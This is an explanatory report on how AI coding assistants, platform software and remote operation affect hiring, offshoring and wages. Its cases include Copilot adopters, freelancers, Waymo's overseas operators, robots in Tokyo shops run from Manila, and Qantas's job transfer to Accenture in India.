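The better-known figure of 29% describes only the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. In the quarterly data, hiring fell by 0.073 log points (about 7%) across all the reviewed firms, while the review raised adoption by 21.5 percentage points. If adoption caused the whole fall, hiring at the firms that adopted because of the review must have dropped by 0.073 / 0.215 = 0.34 log points, or 29%. Dividing by 0.215 also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the estimate is rough and the true effect could be zero.

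Other checks make it more plausible that Copilot caused the slowdown. Contract reviews before the launch had no detectable effect on technical hiring, and those after it had no detectable effect on accountant hiring, which a general hiring freeze would have reduced. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs but didn't take longer to fill them, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them.

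The losses were concentrated in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, though the interval for this estimate also just includes zero. Hiring did not clearly change for experienced software engineers or in less code-heavy fields such as systems engineering. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits started in code-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowers this share to 52%. The number of people leaving did not detectably rise, so the firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

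Beginners gained most from the assistant in customer support, but they lost most of the openings in programming. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the paper's model, a firm can hire people who know less if AI extends what junior staff can do. If AI does the junior tasks itself, the firm hires fewer people but needs them to know more, because they have to catch the AI's mistakes. Copilot can work either way, depending on whether it writes whole blocks of code or helps someone write their own.

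Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programmers often do self-contained coding tasks that a firm can easily specify and check, whereas experienced engineers make design decisions as they code. If they are right, the work Copilot replaces is also the easiest to move to an office in another country.

### Hiring in India

India was the most common offshore location in the sample. In 2021 and 2022, about 58% of the firms had technical staff there, and 83% had at least one employee there. Raymond and Dillon give several reasons why Copilot might have led firms to hire more people in India. It can help with language and explain unfamiliar code to engineers who can't ask a colleague at headquarters. Indian engineers also cost much less, so a firm has a lot to gain if the assistant makes them nearly as productive as engineers at home.

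There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Offshore teams may do more of the well-defined work that Copilot can take over. A firm may also find it easier to cut hiring far from headquarters, where it faces less social pressure and less damage to its reputation.

Raymond and Dillon compared technical hiring in India and in the headquarters country for the 4,509 firms with staff in India. Four quarters after the review, the estimate was −0.060 log points for India (standard error 0.189) and −0.029 for the headquarters country (standard error 0.054). The table converts these estimates into percentages and adds the change in the chance that a firm hired anyone in a quarter. The 95% ranges in brackets are calculated from the standard errors.

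| Effect of a contract review after four quarters | India | Headquarters country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical hires, in quarters with at least one | −6% (−35% to +36%) | −3% (−13% to +8%) |
| Chance of any technical hire in the quarter | +2.9 points (−0.8 to +6.6) | +1.6 points (−3.3 to +6.5) |

Raymond and Dillon conclude that there is no evidence of a shift towards India, and that the slowdown there was, if anything, steeper. The first conclusion is right, but the estimates are much too imprecise to rule out a shift. They are consistent with hiring in India having risen or fallen by a third. The firms hired technical staff in India in only about 28% of quarters, compared with 87% at home, so there is much less data on hiring in India.

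The second row of the table is another reason not to make much of the steeper slowdown. The estimated chance of hiring anyone in India rose by slightly more than it did at home, although neither change is distinguishable from zero. But the first row leaves out quarters without any hires, so a firm that starts hiring a few people in India would show up mainly in the second row.

These are also the effects of reaching a review, and most firms did not adopt Copilot because of one. Scaling the results up to the firms that adopted it for that reason, as in the step from 7% to 29%, would make the ranges several times wider. Raymond and Dillon discuss why offshore work might be easier to automate, but they don't test whether that, social pressure or anything else explains the pattern.

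The comparison also leaves out several ways work could move. It covers India but not Poland, Mexico or the Philippines. It excludes firms that had nobody in India in 2021 or 2022, so it can't show them opening a first office there. Contractors and freelancers can appear in Revelio's data, but an engineer who works for an Indian supplier would normally list the supplier as the employer. If a firm stopped hiring programmers and bought the work from that supplier instead, its own hiring would fall both at home and in India.

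For most of the period, Copilot was also a fairly limited tool that mainly completed code a person had started. Raymond and Dillon note that newer agents can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix real software problems, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5% in 2023 to nearly 80% by early 2026. Such agents could replace more of the offshored coding, but they could also let a small team abroad take on projects it couldn't have handled before. Data that end in June 2025 can't show which effect is larger.

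### Freelancers and Indian suppliers

Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied some of the outside work that the Copilot study could have missed. They used records from a large freelancing website where 91% of transactions cross a border. The clients are mainly in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and many of the freelancers are in South Asia. Betai and Chen had a GPT model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each of more than 2,700 skills. They compared skills with high and low ratings before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using data through 2024.

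For a skill with an average rating, the number of contracts that went to developing countries fell by 34%. Freelancers in developed countries saw no such effect. The presentation gives the fall in the value of these contracts as 43% in one place and 53% in another. The coefficient implies about 41% if the ratings run from 0 to 1, so 43% is probably closer.

The 34% figure compares an average skill with a hypothetical one that AI can't do at all. Even the lowest-rated skills scored above zero, so the figure depends on extending the estimated relationship beyond the data. The ratings are also an AI model's estimates of what AI can do, and the fall could include work that clients moved to another website. Still, clients don't seem to have moved the work to local freelancers, which makes automation the most likely explanation.

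Clients kept hiring freelancers for harder work. Among freelancers who stayed active, jobs per person fell by 37% while average contract value rose by 41%. Betai and Chen found no significant change in these freelancers' total earnings. Freelancers with poor ratings before ChatGPT got better ones afterwards. As in the support study, AI seems to have helped the weaker workers, but in this market there were fewer contracts for them to win.

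Some weaker evidence comes from Indian companies that do outsourced programming and office work. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) covers 13 listed firms. Those with more work that AI could do cut their net hiring from 8.3% of staff a year to 3.1% after 2022, while engineering firms with less of it stayed near 7.7%. With so few firms, the main estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the effect becomes significant when the author keeps only the better-quality data. The slump in technology spending could also have affected the two groups differently.

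None of these tests found that adopting AI led firms to hire more people abroad. The closest evidence that it did is that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025, according to Fortune. That growth is hard to reconcile with a rapid collapse of offshore support work. But it started long before these assistants existed, and there is no comparison group for judging whether AI sped it up or slowed it down.

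## Platforms and remote operators: supervising workers at a distance

The support agents, programmers and freelancers in these studies could work from almost anywhere. Jobs on freelancing websites can therefore move to another country, but couriers and taxi drivers have to be near their customers, so delivery and ride platforms can move only the supervision. Some physical work can also move when remote operators watch or steer a machine from another place.

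### One ride, from request to payment

When a passenger requests a ride, the platform's program picks a driver. Suppose two passengers ask within seconds of each other. Driver 1 is two minutes from passenger A and three from passenger B, while driver 2 is four minutes from A and nine from B. If the program sends the nearest driver to A, who asked first, driver 2 has to go to B, and the passengers wait 11 minutes in total. Sending driver 2 to A and driver 1 to B cuts the total to seven. A human dispatcher could hardly make such comparisons for two thousand cars.

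Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, reviewed case studies of how platforms offer rides to drivers. American drivers had 15 seconds to accept, on a map so zoomed in that someone who didn't know the area couldn't tell where the passenger was. Platforms also withheld the fare and the destination. Drivers could formally refuse a ride, but in Britain Uber required them to accept 80% of offers and logged them out of the app for ten minutes if they turned one down. Most of these studies are from 2015 to 2020, so details such as the 15-second limit may have changed.

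The platform also sets the price. Uber gave drivers a maximum fare that depended on the distance, the city and the supply of drivers. Linking fares to supply replaces part of a shift manager's work. A taxi company that expects a busy Friday evening schedules more drivers, whereas a platform can raise a fare from 12 to 18 so that some drivers log on and some passengers take the bus.

During the trip, the driver's phone reports its location. According to one American study, Uber could cut a driver's pay for taking an inefficient route. Food couriers in Australia could choose their own routes, but the platform called or texted those who headed in the wrong direction or fell behind. In Berlin, Deliveroo notified couriers who had stopped moving, and Foodora's app told late couriers to contact a dispatcher. Couriers in Edinburgh still chose routes partly by their own sense of the city and its risks.

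Afterwards the passenger can rate the driver, and a platform may suspend drivers whose average drops too low. The ten-minute log-out is a very short suspension that needs no human decision, but handling an accusation of assault takes a good deal of judgement. At Uber, customer support representatives were the first to deal with misconduct by drivers or passengers, according to BuzzFeed News' *Contracts And Chaos*.

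Finally, the software pays the driver, and even this step can put pressure on workers. On one British delivery app in Wood's review, couriers who logged out before finishing their deliveries risked not getting their automatic payment.

### Which supervisory jobs can move

A traditional taxi or courier firm would employ a dispatcher, a shift manager and somebody to handle complaints. The table shows which parts of these jobs software does and which parts people do. Its last column is a judgement about which work could be done remotely. Complaint handling is the only one of these jobs for which there is good evidence that platforms have moved the work.

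| Local job | Software | People | Where they could work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatcher | Matches orders, suggests routes, sends warnings | Help when an order goes wrong | Anywhere with the live map and the right language |
| Shift manager | Forecasts demand, offers shifts, adjusts pay | Settle disputes, hire and dismiss | Partly at a distance |
| Complaints desk | Sorts messages, handles simple refunds | Judge serious or unclear cases | A support centre abroad |

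Wood found that Deliveroo and Foodora still employed dispatchers, who watched riders and orders live and helped solve problems.

Between December 2014 and February 2016, about 500 of Uber's support contractors lost their jobs, often without notice. BuzzFeed News reported that the company replaced representatives in the United States with contractors in the Philippines and India, and that the quality of support suffered during the change. Support staff also handled serious complaints. Uber told BuzzFeed that it had received five claims of rape and fewer than 170 of sexual assault between December 2012 and August 2015, according to Fortune (2016).

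The new system relied on a few large sites that Uber called Centers of Excellence. Outsource Accelerator's *Uber to build global customer service center in Manila* lists eight: Manila, Hyderabad, Kraków, Wuhan, San José in Costa Rica, Limerick, Phoenix and Chicago. Uber was therefore centralising support as well as offshoring it, and three of the eight cities are in high-wage countries.

In February 2020 Uber closed its support office in downtown Los Angeles. It told about 80 employees on a Thursday that this was their last day, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *80 employees laid off as Uber closes downtown Los Angeles office*. In a recording that the Los Angeles Times obtained, a manager said that the "outreach and innovation work" would go to "our Manila COE". The manager's words suggest that Uber ran the Manila office itself. If so, the move was offshoring within the company, although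 Rappler, a Philippine news site, called it outsourcing.

Both moves happened before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI can't explain them. The app's records probably helped, because a support agent in Manila can see the route, fare and times of a disputed ride in Los Angeles without knowing the city. The records are less useful when a driver and a passenger disagree about what was said in the car.

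More recently, platforms have cut support jobs and named AI as a reason. Uber cut 10% of its customer support staff in July 2026 to simplify operations, bring people together in person and "continue to embrace AI", according to Engadget's *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*. The vice president in charge said the department needed an effective organisation "to layer AI on", so the reorganisation seems to be as much preparation for AI as a result of it.

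Just Eat Takeaway, a Dutch food-delivery company, announced about 450 job cuts in September 2025, including 175 at its office in Enschede. Eurofound's *Just Eat Takeway, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) records that the cuts mainly affected customer service and sales administration, where AI would take over many routine tasks. An investment firm had just bought the company, and acquisitions are also a common reason for job cuts.

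Three years earlier, Skip The Dishes, a Canadian subsidiary of the same company, had dismissed about 350 contact-centre workers in Winnipeg who served several countries, Global News reported. These workers were already working away from the places where couriers rode, but the company's statement about a review of its "global logistics workforce" doesn't show who took over their work.

Foodora's 2024 restructuring in Austria affected the two groups of workers differently. The company planned to cut 128 jobs, close its seven grocery outlets and outsource customer service, while its 3,000 riders stayed, according to Eurofound's *Foodora, Outsourcing in Austria* (2024). The entry doesn't name the supplier's country, so the outsourced work may have stayed in Austria.

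### Control and pay in local platform work

Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo (2024), in *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, found that a large German delivery company used its courier app mainly to keep routes short and share out orders efficiently. They found no evidence that the company used it to profile or discipline individual couriers. The app recorded speed, distance and response times, and showed the arrival time in red when a courier was late, but it imposed no automatic penalty. Couriers didn't have to complete more than two deliveries an hour.

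The study is small, with 14 interviews of 11 people in 2022 and 2023. Only two of the interviews were with couriers who didn't sit on the works council, which employees elect to represent them. The works council suspected that managers used performance data in appraisal talks, and the researchers couldn't rule this out. The company also gave its couriers employment contracts, which many platforms don't, so the result may not apply to freelancers.

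Couriers were unsure how the company used their data, and one feared that criticising it would lead to worse orders. Members of the works council used their programming skills to try to figure out how the app functioned. They wanted the company to track couriers less often, but didn't know whether this would make the orders better or worse. Still, most couriers interviewed accepted tracking as part of the job, and some preferred an app to constant supervision by a person.

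Shift assignment caused more conflict than tracking. Couriers applied for shifts every week and competed for the attractive ones, and the works council complained that couriers were not paid for this planning. The software had taken over part of the shift manager's job, and couriers had taken on another part.

Workers' pay depends heavily on who bears the cost of waiting time. In the call-centre example, 10 agents' worth of calls required 14 agents, and the firm paid all 14. A platform that pays per delivery pays for 10 couriers' worth of work however many couriers are logged on, so they are not paid for the time they spend waiting.

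| Couriers logged on | Share of time on an order | Earnings per hour logged on | Platform's hourly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 71% | 10.71 | 150 |
| 20 | 50% | 7.50 | 150 |

The platform has no wage-related reason to limit the number of couriers, and customers get their food sooner when more couriers are waiting. An employer that pays by the hour does have such a reason. Wotschack and colleagues found that the German company used software to keep couriers busy as much of the time as possible, which makes the work more intense but leaves less unpaid or wasted time.

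Companies' claims about pay can leave out waiting time. After couriers in Britain complained about their pay in November 2025, Just Eat replied that couriers earned significantly more than the national living wage on average "for the time they are on an order". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), which collects allegations against companies, reproduces the statement. In the example, 15 an hour on an order could mean 10.71 or 7.50 an hour over the whole shift. Just Eat's claim could therefore be true of couriers who earned less than the minimum wage for the hours they were available.

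A platform can't move deliveries in Vienna to a country with lower wages, but it can cut labour costs by changing riders' contracts. Lieferando, which belongs to Just Eat Takeaway, ended the employment contracts of about 600 Austrian riders in 2025 and switched to freelancers. According to Eurofound, it argued that rivals already using freelancers had lower labour costs. The company also planned mass redundancies among its drivers in Germany that year. Eurofound's *Lieferando, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) reports that the union suspected subcontractors would later offer many of these drivers worse terms.

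In Spain, by contrast, Glovo had started employing its riders directly. Eurofound records that less than a year later, in March 2026, the company proposed redundancies affecting up to 750 riders in 60 cities. The timing suggests that direct employment made the riders too expensive, but the market could also have changed.

Migrants may have the least power to refuse poor terms. French advocacy groups filed a criminal complaint against Deliveroo and Uber Eats in May 2026, accusing them of human trafficking. The groups argue that couriers are "completely dependent" on the platforms, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026). To prove these allegations, a prosecutor would have to show far more than low pay.

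A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames driverless taxis for falling pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). That is plausible, since driverless taxis compete with drivers for rides. A good test would compare drivers' earnings in Atlanta with those in similar cities that have no driverless taxis.

### Online freelancers

A freelancer who designs logos in Dhaka for a client in Chicago needs neither a visa nor an office. A website matches them and handles the payment and reviews, so the client can easily move a small task abroad and just as easily stop buying it.

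For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, and 16, including 13 of the users, said it was replacing freelance work. Most of the 16 expected other people to lose out, such as beginners or freelancers in a different field. One web developer, for example, worried about graphic designers but thought demand for websites was still high.

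Several freelancers described falling prices. One former designer said that freelancers in his community had kept to an unwritten minimum of five dollars for a logo, until people began to charge one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. A marketing freelancer said that clients justified low offers by telling her they could do the job with AI. That claim can push the price down even if the client never uses AI or is wrong about what it can do.

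Clients also do more of the work themselves. One developer said that clients often built 60 to 70% of a software project with AI before getting stuck, and then needed a fairly senior programmer for the rest. In that case, most of the work has moved from the freelancer's country back to the client, who does it with AI.

Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers adopt AI to stay competitive, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, everyone can do the task quickly and its price falls. The interviews support both claims better than the link between them. No one said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and only three people described price pressure directly. Of the 30 participants, 25 were students, so experienced full-time freelancers might give a different account.

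Larger datasets confirm that demand fell. Hasan reports that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in 2025 that, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on a leading platform for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Betai and Chen's rougher estimate of 34% fewer contracts for developing countries is more relevant to Bangladesh. Together, the estimates suggest that clients cut demand for work exposed to AI by roughly a fifth to a third. The tools have improved a lot since, so the current loss could well be larger.

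Betai and Chen found that the average contract of freelancers who stayed active rose in value by 41%, while Hasan's designers describe cheaper logos. Both could be true, because the average job is worth more when low-priced jobs make up a smaller share of the total. A designer might sell ten logos at 5 dollars each and two complete brand designs at 50 dollars each, earning 150 dollars from 12 jobs, or 12.50 per job. If the designer then sells only four logos, at 2 dollars each, and two brand designs at the same price as before, the six jobs bring in 108 dollars, or 18 per job. The average job is worth 44% more, although no price has risen and the logo price has fallen by 60%. To find out whether prices have risen or fallen, a researcher would need to track the price of the same task over time.

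### Driverless taxis and operators in the Philippines

Remote operation can turn part of a driver's job into office work. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, revealed that it had remote operators in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, asked seven companies, including Waymo, about the practice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that half of Waymo's remote operators work overseas and that the other six companies use none abroad.

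Waymo's operators answer questions from the driving software when it can't interpret a scene, but they don't drive the cars, and the software can reject their answers. Simpler questions go to staff both abroad and in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a team based only in the United States handles more complex tasks, such as dealing with emergency services after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, for instance, an operator in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

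About 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is 43 vehicles per operator, but many are parked or charging. The fleet drives about four million miles a week. If it averages 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 vehicles are moving at any moment, or 23 per operator.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, but Waymo's own figures limit how much help its cars can get. With seventy operators on duty at any time, Waymo has 11,760 operator hours a week for about 400,000 rides. Even if the operators were never idle and each helped one car at a time, they could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes per ride.

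Moving the operators abroad therefore saves little compared with removing the driver. Waymo's statement doesn't include pay, so this example uses the invented wages from earlier, 30 an hour at home and 10 abroad. At those wages, an operator who covers 23 moving cars costs 1.30 per car-hour at home and 0.43 abroad. Replacing a driver with an operator at home saves 28.70 per car-hour, before the cost of the technology, and moving the operator abroad saves another 0.87. The second saving could still be worth having across the company. If 35 of the 70 operators on duty are abroad, it comes to 700 an hour, or about 6 million a year.

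These figures describe the service in February. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all its US freeway rides in November 2026 after a California regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways. Its mileage and need for help may have changed.

### Slow connections and wrong answers

A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an operator in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the operator is overseas. A car going 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. The delay matters if someone has to brake, but hardly at all if the car has already stopped and is waiting for advice. The operator probably needs much longer than a tenth of a second just to look at the picture.

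Driving a car remotely is more sensitive to delay than giving it advice. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for advice. Tesla lets its operators take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, but gave Markey no figures for delay.

When the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars look for a safe place to stop, usually at the side of the road. This protects against a lost signal as long as the car can find such a place by itself, but not against an operator who gives a wrong answer over a working connection.

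On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car's software then prompted a remote operator to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator replied "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

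Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice, which seems fair. The office also raises the possibility that the operator had no American driving licence or had a slow connection. Its report treats both as risks of working overseas, but this operator was in Novi, Michigan. The NTSB hasn't determined the cause, and the case doesn't show whether staff in the Philippines would do better or worse.

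Overseas operators may still lack local knowledge. Waymo requires them to have a driving licence from their own country, where traffic rules differ from American ones. The company could teach them the American rules and test them, as call centres train agents on products they have never used. Comparing error rates on the same questions across sites would show whether this is enough.

### Robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

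In some Japanese convenience shops, a robot puts drinks on the shelves and people in the Philippines help when it fails. The robot, made by the Tokyo company Telexistence, moves along a rail behind the refrigerator. It can handle up to 1,000 containers a day, according to *One Cool Robot*. In 2019, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government suggested that such robots might one day have operators in other countries, and that workers in several time zones could keep shops open all night.

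By 2025 about 60 people in Manila were watching robots in more than 300 shops. If a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and pick it up with joysticks. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes these details from an article by the news site Rest of World. According to Slashdot's summary of the same article, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, the operators step in about 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month.

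A 2023 job advert, Astro Robotics' *VR Operator*, supports the pay figure. It offered 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month, somewhat under 300 dollars, for eight-hour shifts in an office in Makati, Metro Manila. The company listed call-centre experience among the qualifications and treated Japanese as a bonus. An operator who picks up cans doesn't need to talk to anyone in the shop, so language restricts the choice of country much less than in customer support.

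Each operator may watch up to 50 robots, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. The average is probably lower. The office runs day and night, so filling one post takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week. Sixty employees would fill about 14 posts, or one post for every 21 robots if each shop has one robot.

The 4% figure is also ambiguous. If each robot needed a person for 4% of its working time, 50 robots would keep two people busy, so one operator couldn't look after them. If 4% refers to attempts to move a container, a robot handling 1,000 a day would need help 40 times. Across 300 robots, that would be 12,000 interventions a day. Each of the 14 operators on duty would handle about 36 an hour, with about 100 seconds for each intervention.

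A slow response does less harm in shelf-stocking than in a taxi. A robot that loses its connection can presumably stop where it is, and the worst result is an empty shelf or a can on the floor until somebody in the shop deals with it. This makes the job a good candidate for remote work, although someone still has to be nearby when the robot breaks.

The Manila jobs may not have replaced jobs in Tokyo. Juan Paolo Villonco, the founder of Astro Robotics, said it was hard to find people in Japan to stack shelves. In the Polish warehouses, employers filled such gaps with migrants, but Japan has been reluctant to admit more of them. If the shops couldn't have hired anyone, the robots added work in Manila without taking much from Tokyo.

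The operators' work also trains the AI meant to replace them. If 4% is a share of time, 300 robots create enough work to keep 12 operators constantly busy, and the square-root rule from the call-centre example gives a staff of 16 on duty. If better AI reduced the share to 1%, there would be enough work for 3 constantly busy operators, and the staff would fall to 5. Telexistence would then need about 1,200 robots to create as much work for people in Manila as 300 do now.

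## Office relocations attributed to AI: Qantas and similar cases

In the Japanese shops, it is fairly clear which work the robot does and which work people in Manila do. Companies that move office jobs rarely give that much detail, even when they attribute the move to AI. In Australia, this has led to a public dispute. Jose and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, that unions accuse large employers of AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts that have another main cause. The unions say that cause is cheaper labour abroad.

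Four questions help to test such claims:

1. Was the AI working before the jobs moved?
2. Does it do the tasks that the company cut?
3. Did the company or its supplier hire people elsewhere for the same tasks?
4. Would the wage gap alone explain the move?

### How the answers fit together

Automation is the best explanation when a working program does the tasks and the company hired nobody elsewhere to do them. If people abroad now do the work, AI hasn't automated it, but AI may still have caused the move. In the earlier cost comparison, for example, one hypothetical task moved abroad only after AI had lowered the cost of distance. The wage gap was just as large before, so the gap alone can't explain the move.

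The wage gap also does little to explain when a company moves jobs. Accountants in Sydney have earned far more than accountants in Bengaluru for decades, so a company that moves its accounts department in 2026 probably had some further reason to act then. The reason could be a better assistant program, but it could equally be a bad year or a rival that moved first.

| AI before the move | People elsewhere doing the same tasks | Wage gap large enough alone | Most likely explanation |
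| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the tasks | No | Irrelevant | Automation |
| Helps distant staff do them | Yes | No | AI made the move worthwhile |
| Helps distant staff do them | Yes | Yes | Offshoring that AI may have made easier |
| Not in use | Yes | Yes | Ordinary offshoring |
| Not in use | No | Irrelevant | Less demand, or fewer people doing the same work |

A company may also move or cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work in two years, even if AI does none of it yet. Outsiders can seldom check whether this expectation caused the decision, because the evidence would be in the company's internal budgets and project plans.

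### Qantas

On 10 November 2026 Qantas, Australia's largest airline, announced a multi-year partnership with the consulting and outsourcing company Accenture. It expects the deal to affect about 850 corporate jobs, or 3% of its 28,000 employees in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Qantas expects to have the first changes, which cover finance, procurement, marketing and human resources, in place by mid-2027. AFP's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace* (2026) instead reports that the cuts will begin in mid-2027. The jobs are mainly at the head office in Sydney. In an internal memo quoted in Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026), the company said it wanted to "simplify" its corporate functions and "reduce duplication".

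Chief executive Vanessa Hudson gave staff a more technological explanation. Qantas runs more than 1,000 old applications that were not designed to work together. Modernising them and connecting their data would help the airline use AI, and Hudson called this work "the critical next step", according to Times of Oman's *Qantas Airways to outsource 850 head-office jobs to Accenture* (2026). She also said that other organisations were already using AI to transform how they work, and that "standing still is not an option for us", as quoted in Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026).

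The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected employees, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The union would have preferred the airline to invest in the technology locally, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026).

Qantas said that Accenture will deliver most of the services from India and some from Australia, and that automation and AI will transform them further over time. The jobs therefore appear to be moving before AI changes the work, and Qantas gave no date for that change. Reports of the deal don't name any program that already pays invoices or chooses suppliers at the airline, so there is no good reason to think AI does the tasks that Qantas is cutting.

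People elsewhere will do at least a large part of the work, but the number is unknown. Some of the 850 jobs will go to Accenture's teams in India, some will go to its teams in Australia, and others may disappear when Qantas removes duplication. The 850 is therefore an upper limit on the number that go to India. According to Novaknown's blog post *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), Qantas has not disclosed how many jobs software would replace, what the contract is worth or how much it expects to save.

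Fewer than 850 people may end up without a job, because Qantas wants to move as many as it can to other roles. But the thousands of jobs it says it has added in recent years are operational, and office staff such as accountants can't easily move into roles such as aircraft engineering.

The wage gap could plausibly explain the move without AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose each post costs A$150,000 a year in Sydney, including overheads, and Accenture does the same work for A$60,000. Moving all 850 posts would save A$76.5 million a year, and the work could take two and a half times as much labour in India before the saving disappeared. Qantas also has a history of outsourcing that did not involve generative AI. In 2020 it outsourced the work of about 1,700 ground staff, which the courts later found unlawful.

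The airline's finances help explain why it acted in 2026. Its net profit for the year to June fell by 19.8% to A$1.3 billion, and high fuel costs took A$420 million off the result. It also cancelled a planned share buyback. However, the hypothetical saving would have covered less than a fifth of that A$420 million, and the actual saving won't start until 2027. The deal therefore looks more like a permanent cut in overheads than an emergency response to fuel prices.

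Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, told Jose and Chen that this appeared to be conventional outsourcing. If AI was making the jobs redundant, Gal asked, why did the work first have to go to another group of employees? The old applications Hudson described partly explain this. A program can't easily process an invoice when the order, the contract and the payment are in three unconnected systems, so people have to do it in the meantime, but that doesn't explain why those people should be in India. Hudson also told staff that Qantas "cannot hire at the pace this work needs", which is a good reason to buy data and AI expertise from Accenture but, as Novaknown points out, a poor reason to move the procurement desk.

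On this evidence, Qantas is outsourcing and offshoring the work now and hopes to automate some of it later. The wage saving was probably the main reason, and if so, "AI washing" is a fair description of Hudson's emphasis on the speed of AI. The charge is less fair to the company's public statement, which said openly that the work would go to India and that AI would follow. Some of the confusion came from headlines that called the whole plan an AI overhaul.

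Qantas and the union also disagree about what the airline told the union. In August 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that a plan called Project iQ could send up to 1,000 jobs to India. Qantas replied that it was in early talks with Accenture and had decided nothing, according to HR Leader. After the announcement, Scott Cowen, the union's assistant national secretary, said Qantas had told the union there was no plan to offshore any jobs. In another statement he said only that there had been no plan to offshore 1,000. Qantas denies ever promising that no jobs would go abroad. The dispute matters for trust between the two sides, but it provides little evidence about whether AI caused the move.

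### Moving the work first and automating it later

Qantas and Accenture have a reasonable argument that moving and standardising office work can be a step towards automating it. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told analysts in 2025 that the biggest barrier to using AI was reorganising the work rather than the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that many clients had a successful trial but couldn't extend it to the whole company. Accenture sells this kind of reorganisation, so Sweet has a commercial interest in saying so. But Kuehne+Nagel's managers also expected their quickest AI gains in processes they had already standardised and, typically, moved to cheaper countries.

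When a company hands work over to another office, it has to write its procedures down. Experts in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (2026), an Associated Press article on rehiring published by KSL, said that companies often document tasks like bookkeeping and data processing poorly. A new team in India needs written instructions for work that an employee who has paid the same suppliers for ten years can do from memory. A programmer can then use the same instructions to automate the work.

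A supplier can also spread the cost of automation over several clients. If a program that matches invoices costs A$3 million to build and saves A$1 million a year at one airline, the airline recovers the cost in three years. A supplier using the program for three similar airlines would recover it in one year. Hudson said that Accenture already does this work for other airlines, so the same may be true here if the airlines' procedures are alike.

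Moving jobs first can make financial sense even for a company that expects to automate the work fairly soon. In the earlier cost example, a move that cost 30,000 per job took 15 months to pay off. But part of the 30,000 was severance pay, which the firm would also owe if it kept the employee until software replaced them. If severance accounts for 20,000, the move adds only 10,000, which the firm recovers in five months. The firm will also have fewer employees of its own to dismiss when it automates the work.

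The Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column, quoted by Novaknown, describes offshoring first and automating later as increasingly common in corporate Australia. The plan is coherent, but the wage savings make the move profitable even if the automation never comes.

There are also reasons to doubt that automation will follow the move. Standardising the work doesn't require moving it, so Qantas could have connected its systems and rewritten its procedures in Sydney, with the people who know the exceptions. Cheap labour also makes automation less attractive. In the invented example of the forwarding desk, software saved far less money once the clerks were abroad.

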